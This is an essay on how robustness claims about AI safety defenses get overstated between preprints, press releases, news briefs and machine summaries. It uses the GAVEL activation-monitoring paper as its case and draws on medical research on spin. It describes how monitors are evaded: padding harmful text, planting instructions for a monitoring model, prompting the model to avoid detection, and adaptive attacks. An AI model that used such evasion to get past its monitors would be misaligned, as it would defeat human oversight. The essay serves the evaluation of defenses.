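# How claims about AI safety defenses change between preprint and trade press

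## What a robustness claim says and how it reaches the news

People can get large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to do things that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as drafting a phishing email or sending a private file to a stranger. A defense is a method for stopping this. Papers that propose a defense usually report how often it stopped attacks in the authors' tests, and under what conditions. A robustness claim is a statement that a defense holds against attack, to some degree and under some conditions.

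Universities and companies repeat these claims in announcements, journalists repeat them in news stories, and software repeats them in automatic summaries. Eventually someone has to decide whether to rely on the defense or pay for it, and that person needs to know the test conditions as much as the number. A method that is "robust" against a list of last year's attacks may give no protection against someone who has studied the method itself. Readers can't tell from the word "robust" alone which of the two the researchers tested.

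### Attacks, attackers and success rates

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Those instructions turn the model away from the user's task. A success rate for jailbreaks doesn't show how often prompt injections succeed.

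The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. A defense that stops a teenager with a free account may not even slow down a criminal group that has its own copy of the defense.

Researchers measure the result as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals that are achieved. They must specify which, because the two can differ greatly for the same defense. Papers about detectors often report the share of attacks that the detector caught instead.

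Researchers can test a defense with a static attack set or with adaptive attacks. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks collected before the test. It takes little effort to run, anyone can rerun it, and rival defenses can be compared on the same attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack using knowledge of the particular defense. Adaptive testing takes skill and time, and two teams may get different results just because one is better at attacking.

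### Why the strongest attacker sets the standard

Engineers test most products against the conditions they expect, such as traffic and wind for a bridge. Attackers, unlike wind, search for a defense's weak points and target them. Once one attacker finds a way through, they can reuse it or post it for others, and the defense's good record against less skilled attackers matters much less. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by the strongest attacker its threat model allows.

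One working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, but no amount of testing can prove it sound. A hundred failed attacks show only that those hundred failed, unless they were drawn at random from a larger pool. In that case, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the attacks in the pool would succeed. This bound doesn't apply to attacks that nobody had thought of when the pool was assembled, and capable adversaries invent new attacks.

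A static set is also weak because the designers of a defense have usually seen the well-known attacks and may have fitted the defense to them, knowingly or not. A near-perfect score can then mean only that the defense recognizes the attacks on the list. Adaptive testing addresses this problem and can produce very different results. In 2025 one team used it to break twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

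### One percent, two hundred times

Take an invented defense that lets through 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. Any single attempt fails with probability 0.99. Two in a row fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and 200 in a row with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.13. An attacker who may try 200 times therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

If a defense lets through a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

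The same defense can correctly be reported as having an attack success rate of 1% or 87%. The rate is 1% if researchers count individual attempts, and 87% if they count goals and allow 200 tries at each. A headline writer who finds "1%" in an abstract can't infer the other number unless the abstract also gives the unit and the number of tries.

If the defense is made ten times better, so that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 200 tries still has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and 2,000 tries bring that chance back to 86%. To keep it below 1% for an attacker with 200 tries, the defense would have to stop all but about one attempt in 20,000. Limiting how often a person may try and suspending accounts that keep trying can help as much as a better filter, so these measures belong in the threat model.

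Real attempts are rarely independent. This usually favors the attacker, who learns something from each refusal or partial answer, though it can favor the defender if every success depends on one odd trick that the attacker never tries. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds a tenth of a percentage point to the next attempt's chance. The attacker then has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, compared with 39% for one who learns nothing, and is almost certain to succeed within 200. An attacker with a private copy of the defense can practice on it first, so even the first attempt the defender sees is informed by that practice.

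### From preprint to buyer

A robustness claim usually starts in a preprint, a paper that researchers post publicly without waiting for peer review, most often on the server arXiv. The paper opens with an abstract, a paragraph or so containing what the researchers most want readers to know. The university's press office or the company's communications staff may turn the paper into a press release or a blog post. Reporters in the trade press, the outlets written for people who work in technology or security, write a story from the release, the paper or an interview. Other outlets shorten that story to a brief. Software then condenses the brief, the story or the abstract into a machine summary. A security manager who controls a budget reads one of these texts.

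Almost every step from preprint to trade press shortens the text. Writers tend to keep the numbers because they are already short, but the conditions attached to them take a sentence or a page and can be lost without anyone acting in bad faith. Medical researchers call reporting that makes a result look better than the evidence warrants "spin", whether or not it is intentional, and have formally studied it for years.

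The value of a robustness claim depends largely on five details, which a reader can look for in the paper, the news story and the sales page.

1. The threat model: what the attacker knows, can do and can spend, including the number of tries.
2. The kind of attack tested: a static set, general attacks that work on many systems, or adaptive attacks on this defense in particular.
3. The figure with its conditions. A success rate of 1% needs its unit, the model, the attacks and the rate without the defense, since a fall from 80% to 1% and a fall from 2% to 1% end at the same place. False alarms count here too. A filter that refuses everything stops every attack.
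4. Known failures: the attacks, topics or languages where the authors themselves found the defense weak.
5. The strength of the verb. "Reduces" admits that some attacks get through. "Blocks" and "prevents" do not, unless a number follows at once.

A short news item cannot include every detail of a robustness claim, and an omission is a fault only when the missing detail would have changed a reader's decision. Verbs deserve particular suspicion because they can change within a few lines. *NIST Just Proved It* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Darktrace about research from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "proved" in its headline and "argues" in the summary beneath it.

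### GAVEL, from the appendix to the sales pitch

One 2026 example shows most of the path a robustness claim takes to the news. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) described a way to monitor a language model through its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text. Ordinary safety filters check the input and output text instead. GAVEL stands for Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic.

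GAVEL uses 23 "cognitive elements", small units of behavior or subject matter such as making a threat, creating content, taxation and personal information. For each element, an AI model wrote short examples. The monitored model was then asked to revise them while thinking about the element, and its activations were recorded. A small neural network was trained on these recordings to recognize the elements token by token. Users combine the elements into logical rules. The rule for tax scams fires if the model has both made a threat and dealt with taxation within the monitored part of the conversation, which in the experiments was usually all of it. The phishing rule requires content creation and at least one of three other elements: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. Users can change a rule without retraining anything, and the monitoring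 adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to write.

In the abstract, the authors claim better precision (in practice, fewer false alarms), easier customization, and decisions that people can inspect, but they do not claim robustness. Their evidence for precision is good within its setting. They tested nine kinds of misuse, with 100 harmful conversations for each and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. GAVEL's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful conversations it caught and harmless ones it left alone, was 96%, with almost no false alarms. A classifier they trained on whole categories of misuse reached 92% and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations.

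Even this more modest claim depends on the test conditions. An AI model wrote the test conversations. On two public collections of everyday dialogue, GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8% and 8.8% of conversations. Using rules that the authors' software generated, it caught 97% of the politically risky examples from one outside benchmark and 76% of the phishing examples from another. The 97% figure appears in the body of the paper and the 76% figure in an appendix.

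Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL under attack, and the results are impressive, though limited in scope. For comparison, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, read the same conversations as text, with instructions on what to look for. Without an attack, the two did about equally well. The researchers then tried three attacks: surrounding the harmful text with harmless text, planting instructions for a monitoring model to drop its task, and asking the model that writes the text to avoid detection. Under the first attack, GPT-4's detection rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the kind of misuse, while GAVEL's stayed between 86% and 100%.

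The request to avoid detection gave more mixed results. GAVEL equaled or beat GPT-4 on eight kinds of misuse, catching at least 95% of each. It caught 71% of tax scams, while GPT-4 caught 91%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting a tax scam past GAVEL within three attempts. The 71% figure, too, is in the appendix; the body of the paper states that GAVEL "remains robust across these vectors".

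GAVEL's threat model has one stated assumption, that the attacker can strip harmless padding from the output afterwards, so an attack succeeds if the model produces the harmful content at all. This is a sensible and fairly strict way to score an attack, but it doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets or what the attacker knows about GAVEL.

None of the three attacks was an adaptive attack on GAVEL. They are general methods for getting past systems that read text, and planted instructions in particular can do little against a detector that takes no instructions. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might try to produce harmful behavior without setting off the matching elements, but it calls this a theoretical risk and leaves it to future work. It argues that such an attack would be difficult because a scam built on threats, for example, needs the threats. The argument is plausible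 but untested. Testing it is more urgent than usual because the paper wants organizations to share rules openly, as security teams already do with Snort and YARA, two tools for spotting malicious network traffic and files, and attackers can read open rules too. The caveat appears in a separate paragraph on attacks, so a reader who checks only the discussion of limitations, which covers rigidity, scale and subjectivity, will miss it.

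By the summer, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main peer-reviewed venues in machine learning, had included the *GAVEL* preprint in its 2026 program, and the researchers were due to present the method at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. The trade publication SC Media covered the method on July 29 in *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a three-paragraph brief that credits an article in Dark Reading, another security news outlet.

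The writer of the brief called the approach "a more robust defense against malicious use" and gave no figures. The comparison is evidently with filters that only read text, and the paper supports it, at least against GPT-4 and under the attacks the authors chose. The writer also described activation analysis as "language-independent", although the authors had tested four kinds of misuse in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The brief says GAVEL "aims to identify" patterns and "can detect" malicious intent, and this restrained wording matches what the authors measured. "Defense" suggests somewhat more, since they did not test whether GAVEL could stop or correct a model after detecting misuse.

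SC Media also kept the caveat that GAVEL is "still a research project" and presented it as a potential addition to existing security measures. Both points are fair, and a buyer should take them seriously, but they concern how finished the method is. A company could turn GAVEL into a polished product next year without anyone having tested it against adaptive attacks, and a reader of the brief would not know to ask whether anyone had.

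The next version, ThreatCluster's *New AI Security Method Analyzes Internal Activation Patterns for Enhanced Defense*, is an AI-generated summary of the same story for security analysts. ThreatCluster collects reports from more than 20,000 sources, groups those about the same event and gives each group a page with a summary. Each page lists the original articles, but the service is meant to save analysts from opening them all.

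The ThreatCluster summary omits the phrase "still a research project", although it says the researchers "are developing" the method. It calls GAVEL "a significant advancement in AI security", a judgment SC Media had not made, though the paper's own conclusion uses the phrase "paradigm shift". A subtler change is in the reason given for the robustness. SC Media mentioned independence from language and resistance to altered prompts side by side, while ThreatCluster says that independence from language makes GAVEL "more robust against evasion tactics". The paper tests languages and evasion separately, and its results don't show that one causes the other.

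Machine summaries do not always exaggerate a paper's claims. PulseAugur's *GAVEL framework introduces rule-based AI safety via activation monitoring*, labeled as written by Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, credits GAVEL with better precision and interpretability, much as the abstract does. But the abstract does not mention that GAVEL was not tested against an adaptive attacker, so a summary that follows it faithfully omits this too.

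Claims can also reach potential investors without going through the press. ScienceToStartup, a website that assesses research papers as business ideas, had a GPT-4o analysis of GAVEL dated January 27, 2026, six months before the SC Media brief. The analysis proposed a subscription service that customers could "easily integrate" into their existing AI systems. The GAVEL paper contained no test against an attacker who knew how GAVEL worked.

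## How medicine measured spin and its effects

One example like GAVEL can show how a claim changes between a paper and its readers, but not how often this happens or whether readers end up believing something false. Medical researchers have been measuring both for more than fifteen years. They count spin in papers, press releases and news stories, and run experiments in which some people read a text with spin and others read a version without it.

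Most of this work concerns randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older drug. Before starting, they should name a primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Anything else they measure is a secondary outcome. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect.

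### How two readers code a conclusion

In an invented trial of a drug for back pain, the primary outcome is pain after twelve weeks. Patients on the drug and patients on the placebo improve by about the same amount, so the trial has found no benefit. The authors can still write a favorable abstract. They can report that patients on the drug had significantly less pain than at the start, although the same is true of the placebo group. They can emphasize a secondary outcome, such as sleep, or a subgroup, such as patients over 65, in which the drug happened to do better. Had the trial compared the drug with an older one instead, they could call the two "equally effective", although a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

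Chance alone often produces a favorable secondary result that a paper can emphasize. If researchers compare a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent secondary outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance of significantly favoring the drug (the other half of the 5% false-positive rate favors the placebo). The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

To code spin, two people separately compare a paper's conclusion with its primary result and mark any of these moves on a checklist. They then compare checklists and settle disagreements. They don't have to guess at motives, since spin need not be deliberate.

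In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) applied the method to 72 trial reports, selected from 616 published in December 2006, that had two or more parallel groups, a clearly identified primary outcome and no significant result on it. The conclusion of the abstract had spin in 42 of them (58%). Spin was less common in the results section of the abstract (27 papers) and in the title (13). Half of the papers also had spin in the conclusions of the main text, so careless summarizing does not fully explain the spin in the abstracts. In 17 abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with how effective the treatment was.

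The 58% is imprecise because it comes from only 72 papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 70%. But later reviews in other specialties found similar rates. A 2019 review of 93 heart trials, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 48% of abstract conclusions. Noninferiority trials aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (2021) examined 52 cancer trials of this kind that failed to show it, and found spin somewhere in 39 of the reports.

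These studies looked only at disappointing trials, where the temptation to spin results is greatest. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 study of trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, also included successful ones. Spin appeared in 14 of 22 trials that missed their primary outcome and in 9 of 46 that met it. It was less common in successful trials but still occurred, which matters for security because nearly every paper that proposes a defense reports success.

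### From the abstract to the news

A spun abstract might do little harm if press officers and journalists corrected it. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked whether they do. They searched EurekAlert, a free database of science press releases, and found 498 releases from December 2009 to March 2010. They kept the 70 that each reported a single published trial with two groups of patients. For the 41 of these that had news coverage, they coded the news item that devoted the most words to the trial.

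Since about half of these trials had succeeded, the researchers expanded the list of spin types for failed trials to include others, such as unsupported claims of safety. They found at least one type of spin in 28 of the 70 abstract conclusions (40%), 33 of the 70 press releases (47%) and 21 of the 41 news items (51%).

The last of those percentages covers fewer trials, so together they don't show a steady increase in spin from one text to the next. Among the 41 trials with news coverage, 17 abstracts, 19 releases and 21 news items had spin, an increase of two at each stage. In 16 of the 17 cases with a spun abstract, the same spin appeared in both the release and the news item. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three had releases that introduced it, and the news items repeated it in all three cases. Only two news items had spin that was not already in the release.

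Press officers left out information even where they added no spin. Only 10 of the 70 releases mentioned any limitation of the study, and 29 described the primary result without giving a number. One kind of spin became more common, with 11 releases emphasizing how patients improved within their own group, as in the back pain example, compared with six abstracts.

Spin in the abstract was the best predictor of spin in the release. The release had spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did (93%), and in 7 of the 42 where it did not (17%). Releases were therefore 5.6 times as likely to have spin when the abstract did (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11). Small trials and trials in specialized journals also had more spin in their releases, but neither factor remained in the model once the researchers accounted for spin in the abstract. Releases by press officers had spin about as often as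 those from companies and institutions (48% and 47%), and commercial funding made no detectable difference.

Spin in the abstracts may have caused the spin in the releases, since the abstract exists first and a press officer will usually read it. But Yavchitz and colleagues ran an observational study, so other explanations remain open. Scientists who write an upbeat abstract may also brief the press office and supply the quotes, and they might have oversold the trial in the release even if an editor had toned down the abstract. Some results may also be easier to oversell at every stage. The coding could contribute too. The researchers describe hiding the other texts from the people who judged the treatments' benefit, but not from those who coded spin, so a coder who had just found spin in an abstract may have been quicker to see it in the release. Settling the question would require randomly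 assigning press officers to work from spun or corrected abstracts.

Whatever the cause, someone who finds spin in an abstract should still expect to find it in the press release. The study also gives little support to the common complaint that it is journalists who distort careful science.

Coding spin involves a good deal of judgment. A standard measure of agreement between two coders is kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

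κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa for spin averaged 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each coder had seen spin in half of the texts, they would have agreed half of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.56 would mean that they agreed on 78% of the texts and had to discuss the rest. A different pair of coders might well have found spin in 35% or 45% of abstracts instead of 40%.

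In a second measurement, different pairs of assessors read only the full article, only the press release or only the news item, and judged whether patients should get the treatment. They judged 38 of the 70 treatments beneficial from the articles and 55 from the releases, while neutral verdicts fell from 18 to 2. The treatment looked better in the release than in the article in 19 cases, and 16 of those releases had spin. So what the coders called spin went along with a more favorable impression, at least among people who assess trials professionally.

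### University press releases and a different yardstick

The coders in these studies compared a text with the trial's results. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues instead compared press releases and news stories with the wording of the scientific paper. They collected 462 health-related press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than in the paper, stronger claims about cause and effect, and claims about people based on research on animals or cells.

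The researchers ranked phrases by how strongly they implied cause and effect. An observational study may find that wine drinkers get more cancer, but it can't easily show whether wine is the cause, so "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks near the bottom. The stronger phrases, in ascending order, are "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its main statement ranked higher than the strongest one in the paper's abstract or discussion.

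Coders find this easier than judging whether a conclusion fits the data. Where two people coded the same material, about a quarter of the total, they agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. But this method doesn't count spin in the paper itself. If the scientists wrote "increases" in their abstract, a news story that repeats the word is coded as accurate, however weak the study. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their rates to be underestimates.

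Even so, 40% of the releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated what animal or cell research meant for people. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release was faithful to the paper. The researchers express this gap as an odds ratio of about 20, since the odds of exaggeration are 81 to 19 in the first case and 18 to 82 in the second. The percentage of exaggerated stories was 4.5 times as high, so reporting the odds ratio as "20 times more likely" would overstate the finding.

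Two later studies from largely the same group at Cardiff University repeated the comparison. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered 348 releases from the same 20 universities, dated 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded everything.

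| Source of releases | Kind of exaggeration | News exaggerated after exaggerated release | News exaggerated after faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) | Advice | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals or cells to people | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2016) | Advice | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause and effect | 80% | 26% |
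| Universities, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues) | Advice | 49% | 60% |
| | Cause and effect | 82% | 16% |
| | Animals or cells to people | 72% | 9% |

The result for causal claims was stable, but the result for advice disappeared in the replication. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggeration may be the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't overindulge. Because the paper contains no such advice, coders have to record the addition as an exaggeration. Coding security news by rule could create the same problem, since a reporter who adds sensible context can score worse than one who copies the abstract.

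Exaggeration of what animal studies mean for people also fell in the university releases, from 36% in 2011 to 21%. In the meantime, most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research, including in their press releases. The timing suggests that an institutional promise can change how press offices write, though the study can't prove it.

Like the earlier work, these studies are observational. If a paper is easy to exaggerate, the press officer and the journalist might both exaggerate it, even if the journalist never read the release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this but point to other evidence that releases are the main source of science news. They also object to blaming press officers, because most universities draft releases with the scientists and publish them only with their approval.

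Exaggerating a press release doesn't seem to increase its chance of news coverage much, though a modest benefit is possible. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 22, so a real advantage is also possible. An independent Dutch study of 129 university releases, which Bratton and colleagues summarize, found that news outlets were 1.5 times as likely to pick up an exaggerated release, with a confidence interval that barely excluded no effect.

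### What spin does to readers

To find out whether spin changes readers' minds, researchers have to randomize the readers, because counting spin doesn't measure its effect. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) did this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

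Every reader had run trials, been the contact author for a trial report or reviewed grant proposals. Those who read spin still rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The effect is small, and the data are compatible with an almost negligible one. The same readers also rated the trial as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, so some may have suspected a problem and been swayed anyway. They were more interested in reading the full article. The two groups did not differ significantly on how important the study was or whether anyone should run another trial.

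The abstracts in this experiment contained spin when they were published, and the researchers removed it. The ASCO Post's trade press report, *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, wrongly says the researchers rewrote abstracts "to contain spin". A reader could conclude that the experiment tested artificial exaggerations rather than what cancer researchers had written.

A larger experiment in Japan found no such effect. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017), 567 primary care doctors read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion and rated the conclusion's validity, again from 0 to 10. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), a second analysis of the same data, reported that the doctors judged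 the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated.

The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, because the question in one was about the treatment and in the other about the conclusion. They also differed in that the Japanese researchers added missing information about the primary outcome to the methods and results of abstracts that hadn't reported it properly. Any doctor who looked could see that the conclusion didn't follow. If that is why the overstatement had no effect, a plainly reported main result protects readers even when the conclusion goes too far. But the Japanese study didn't compare abstracts with and without the added information, so this is a guess.

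Individual scores also varied a lot around the average. Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 gave it 5 or more out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of giving it a low score, while those with more years since graduation were less likely to do so. But the experienced researchers also gave lower scores to abstracts with nothing wrong in them. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that some had become too strict, which is different from being able to tell good conclusions from bad ones. Only about one in nine of the invited doctors responded, and those who did were probably unusually keen readers of research.

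Titles may affect readers less than editors fear. Many medical journals forbid titles that state a finding, such as "Drug X reduces pain", on the theory that they make readers too confident. Wager, Altman and colleagues (2016) tested titles with and without a stated finding on medical and dental students and doctors in *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* and found no significant difference in confidence in the conclusions.

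Patients reacted much more strongly to spin in the news. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) picked 30 widely shared articles with spin in both the headline and the text. Ten were about laboratory or animal studies, ten about early trials without random assignment and ten about later randomized trials. They rewrote each story without spin and recruited 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers, 300 for each kind of study. Each person read one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

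Readers of the original stories gave higher ratings in all three trials. The difference was 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies (7.5 with spin, 5.8 without), 1.8 for stories about early trials, and 2.3 for stories about randomized trials (7.2 with spin, 4.9 without). All three differences are at least twice as large as the one among cancer clinicians. Boutron and colleagues (2019) suggest that this is because trial specialists interpret research better and can check the figures in an abstract, while a news story often contains more spin and less data.

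Part of the difference probably comes from warnings that the researchers added to the stories when they removed the spin. In stories about animal and laboratory research, they wrote that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in this way are approved for patients. A reader who sees that figure will lower their rating even if the rest of the story is unchanged. The experiment measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding warnings, so it can't separate the two. The combined effect may be more useful to someone deciding how to write a news story, since a good editor would do both.

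The volunteers were not typical of news readers. The researchers emailed 80,763 people to recruit 900 participants, most of whom were women over 50. More than half said they relied on health news for decisions about their own health. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair. The researchers also chose stories with a lot of spin, so the average news story presumably misleads less.

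### Do caveats survive, and do they cost coverage?

Press officers might leave out a caveat because they expect journalists to ignore it or to be put off the story by it. To test this, Sumner and colleagues (2016) pooled their 996 university and journal releases. Only 14% of the releases about observational research warned that the study could not establish cause and effect. When a release included this warning, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. The warnings did not seem to reduce coverage, since 63% of the releases with one were covered, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, 48% of the releases with one were covered and 56% of those without, a difference well within the range of chance.

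Perhaps press officers include caveats mainly when they already know that a study will get attention. Only an experiment could rule this out, and the Cardiff group ran one. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) got nine UK press offices at universities, journals and funders to send them releases shortly before publication. They randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups and suggested different edits for each group. For one group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, for example by using "may increase" or "is associated with" for an observational study. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group of 89 releases got only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any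 suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

Many drafts already had cautious wording before the researchers edited them, and the press offices rejected a large share of the suggested changes, so the experiment's groups differed less than planned. A statement about causality appeared in 40% of the releases in the groups meant to get one and in 17% of the others. The gap in cautious main claims was smaller still, since most releases in every group had them.

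Researchers can analyze such a trial in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned, regardless of what the press offices did. It preserves randomization but can easily miss an effect when the groups end up so similar. An as-treated analysis compares releases by the content journalists received. It is more sensitive but gives up randomization, so press offices that like caveats might also differ in other ways.

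| Share of news stories with | Groups as assigned: changes suggested / not suggested | Releases as issued: feature present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claims that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement or caveat about causality | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant in the analysis by assigned group, while all three differences were significant in the analysis of releases as issued. The two results for caveats conflict less than they appear to. If one in five news stories repeats a caveat from the release, a gap of 23 percentage points between the groups of releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news. The experiment found a gap of that size but was too small to distinguish it from chance.

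Caveats in press releases probably do carry over into news stories some of the time. Stories almost never contained a statement about causality unless the release did, so it seems unlikely that journalists were adding them on their own. But even when the release had one, four out of five stories dropped it. The 46% from the earlier pooled data looks too high, or perhaps that study counted a wider range of warnings.

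Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduced coverage. In the randomized comparison, 55% of releases led to news whether or not the researchers had tried to match the claims to the evidence. Suggesting a causality statement made no significant difference either (53% with the suggestion, 56% without). Releases that actually contained such a statement got more coverage (66% against 52%), but the press offices' own choices may explain that result. A small experiment with trainee journalists, which Bratton and colleagues describe, had a similar result. The trainees chose among press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and neither influenced their choice. They said they went by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

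Press offices may have been changing their habits anyway. In 2014 and 2015, before the experiment, fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causality. During the experiment, more than 30% of drafts had one before anyone suggested a change. Some of this increase may be because the press offices knew researchers were watching, and offices that volunteer for such a study are probably more careful than most. A later paper from the Cardiff group, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), reported a similar decline in overstatement.

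### Where the comparison with security breaks down

All coding of trial conclusions depends on researchers specifying the primary outcome in advance, which Hemming (2022) notes is a key requirement of a randomized trial. Coders can look up that outcome and check whether the conclusion is about it or about something more flattering.

Unlike a clinical trial, a paper on an AI defense usually has no primary outcome set in advance. The authors choose which attacks to run, often while they are still building the defense. They can't test every possible attack, and some haven't been invented yet. A paper's conclusion can therefore match its reported results and still mislead, because the test that would have mattered is missing. The same problem makes it harder to count overstatements in machine-learning papers generally.

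For example, a coder using medicine's criteria for spin would quickly notice that GAVEL leaves its weak result on tax scams to an appendix, since this resembles leaving an awkward outcome out of an abstract. But the coder would not record the more serious gap, the lack of an adaptive attack on GAVEL, because there would be no result to compare with the conclusion.

The medical studies also benefit from a clear line between success and failure. Statistical significance is a crude criterion, but it allows researchers to collect 72 trials whose main result was not significant and see how the authors described them. Security has no agreed attack success rate above which a defense has failed. A filter that lets through 5% of attempts might be fine for spam, but it would not protect dangerous information from people who can try as often as they like.

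An accurate report of a medical trial normally stays accurate, because publishing the trial doesn't change how a tumor behaves. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but not in response to a published paper. Attackers, however, can study a defense as soon as its description is published, so a robustness claim that was accurate in March may be false by April. It would be unfair to accuse a reporter of spin for omitting an attack that didn't exist yet, so anyone who codes security news has to judge each text by what its writer could have known at the time.

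Some medical papers more closely resemble the typical defense paper. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that had measured spin, some of which dealt with the accuracy of diagnostic tests. A diagnostic test is similar to a detector for harmful text, although patients seldom try to evade it as attackers do a detector. Both have a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and authors can oversell either.

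The Cardiff ladder is the easiest of these methods to apply to AI safety papers, because it doesn't require a primary outcome. A coder can check whether a paper's "reduces" has become "prevents" in a press release without knowing anything about the attacks. But the ladder would still miss untested claims in the paper itself, since a news story can repeat them word for word. The evidence on readers is harder to apply, because the people in these experiments were doctors, patients, caregivers and trainee journalists. The results don't show whether a security manager would react more like the cancer specialists, whose ratings shifted by less than a point, or the patients, whose ratings shifted by about two.

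The closest equivalent to a primary outcome in a defense paper is the threat model, the first of the five details to look for in any robustness claim. If a paper states what the attacker knows and can do, a coder can check whether it tests the strongest attacker those assumptions allow. A confident conclusion without such a test would count as spin, much as it does when a trial report doesn't mention a failed primary outcome. Two coders would probably disagree about this more often than about verbs, because judging it requires knowing what a strong attack looks like. They also couldn't apply the rule to a paper with an incomplete threat model, such as GAVEL.

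## Overstatement in AI papers, news about preprints and machine summaries

Medicine's usual criteria for spin don't cover tests the authors never ran, but reviewers of medical prediction models have found a way to count one kind of missing test. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying within a year, and researchers increasingly build them with machine learning. A model may work well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others, so it needs an external validation, a test on patients from another source, before doctors rely on it.

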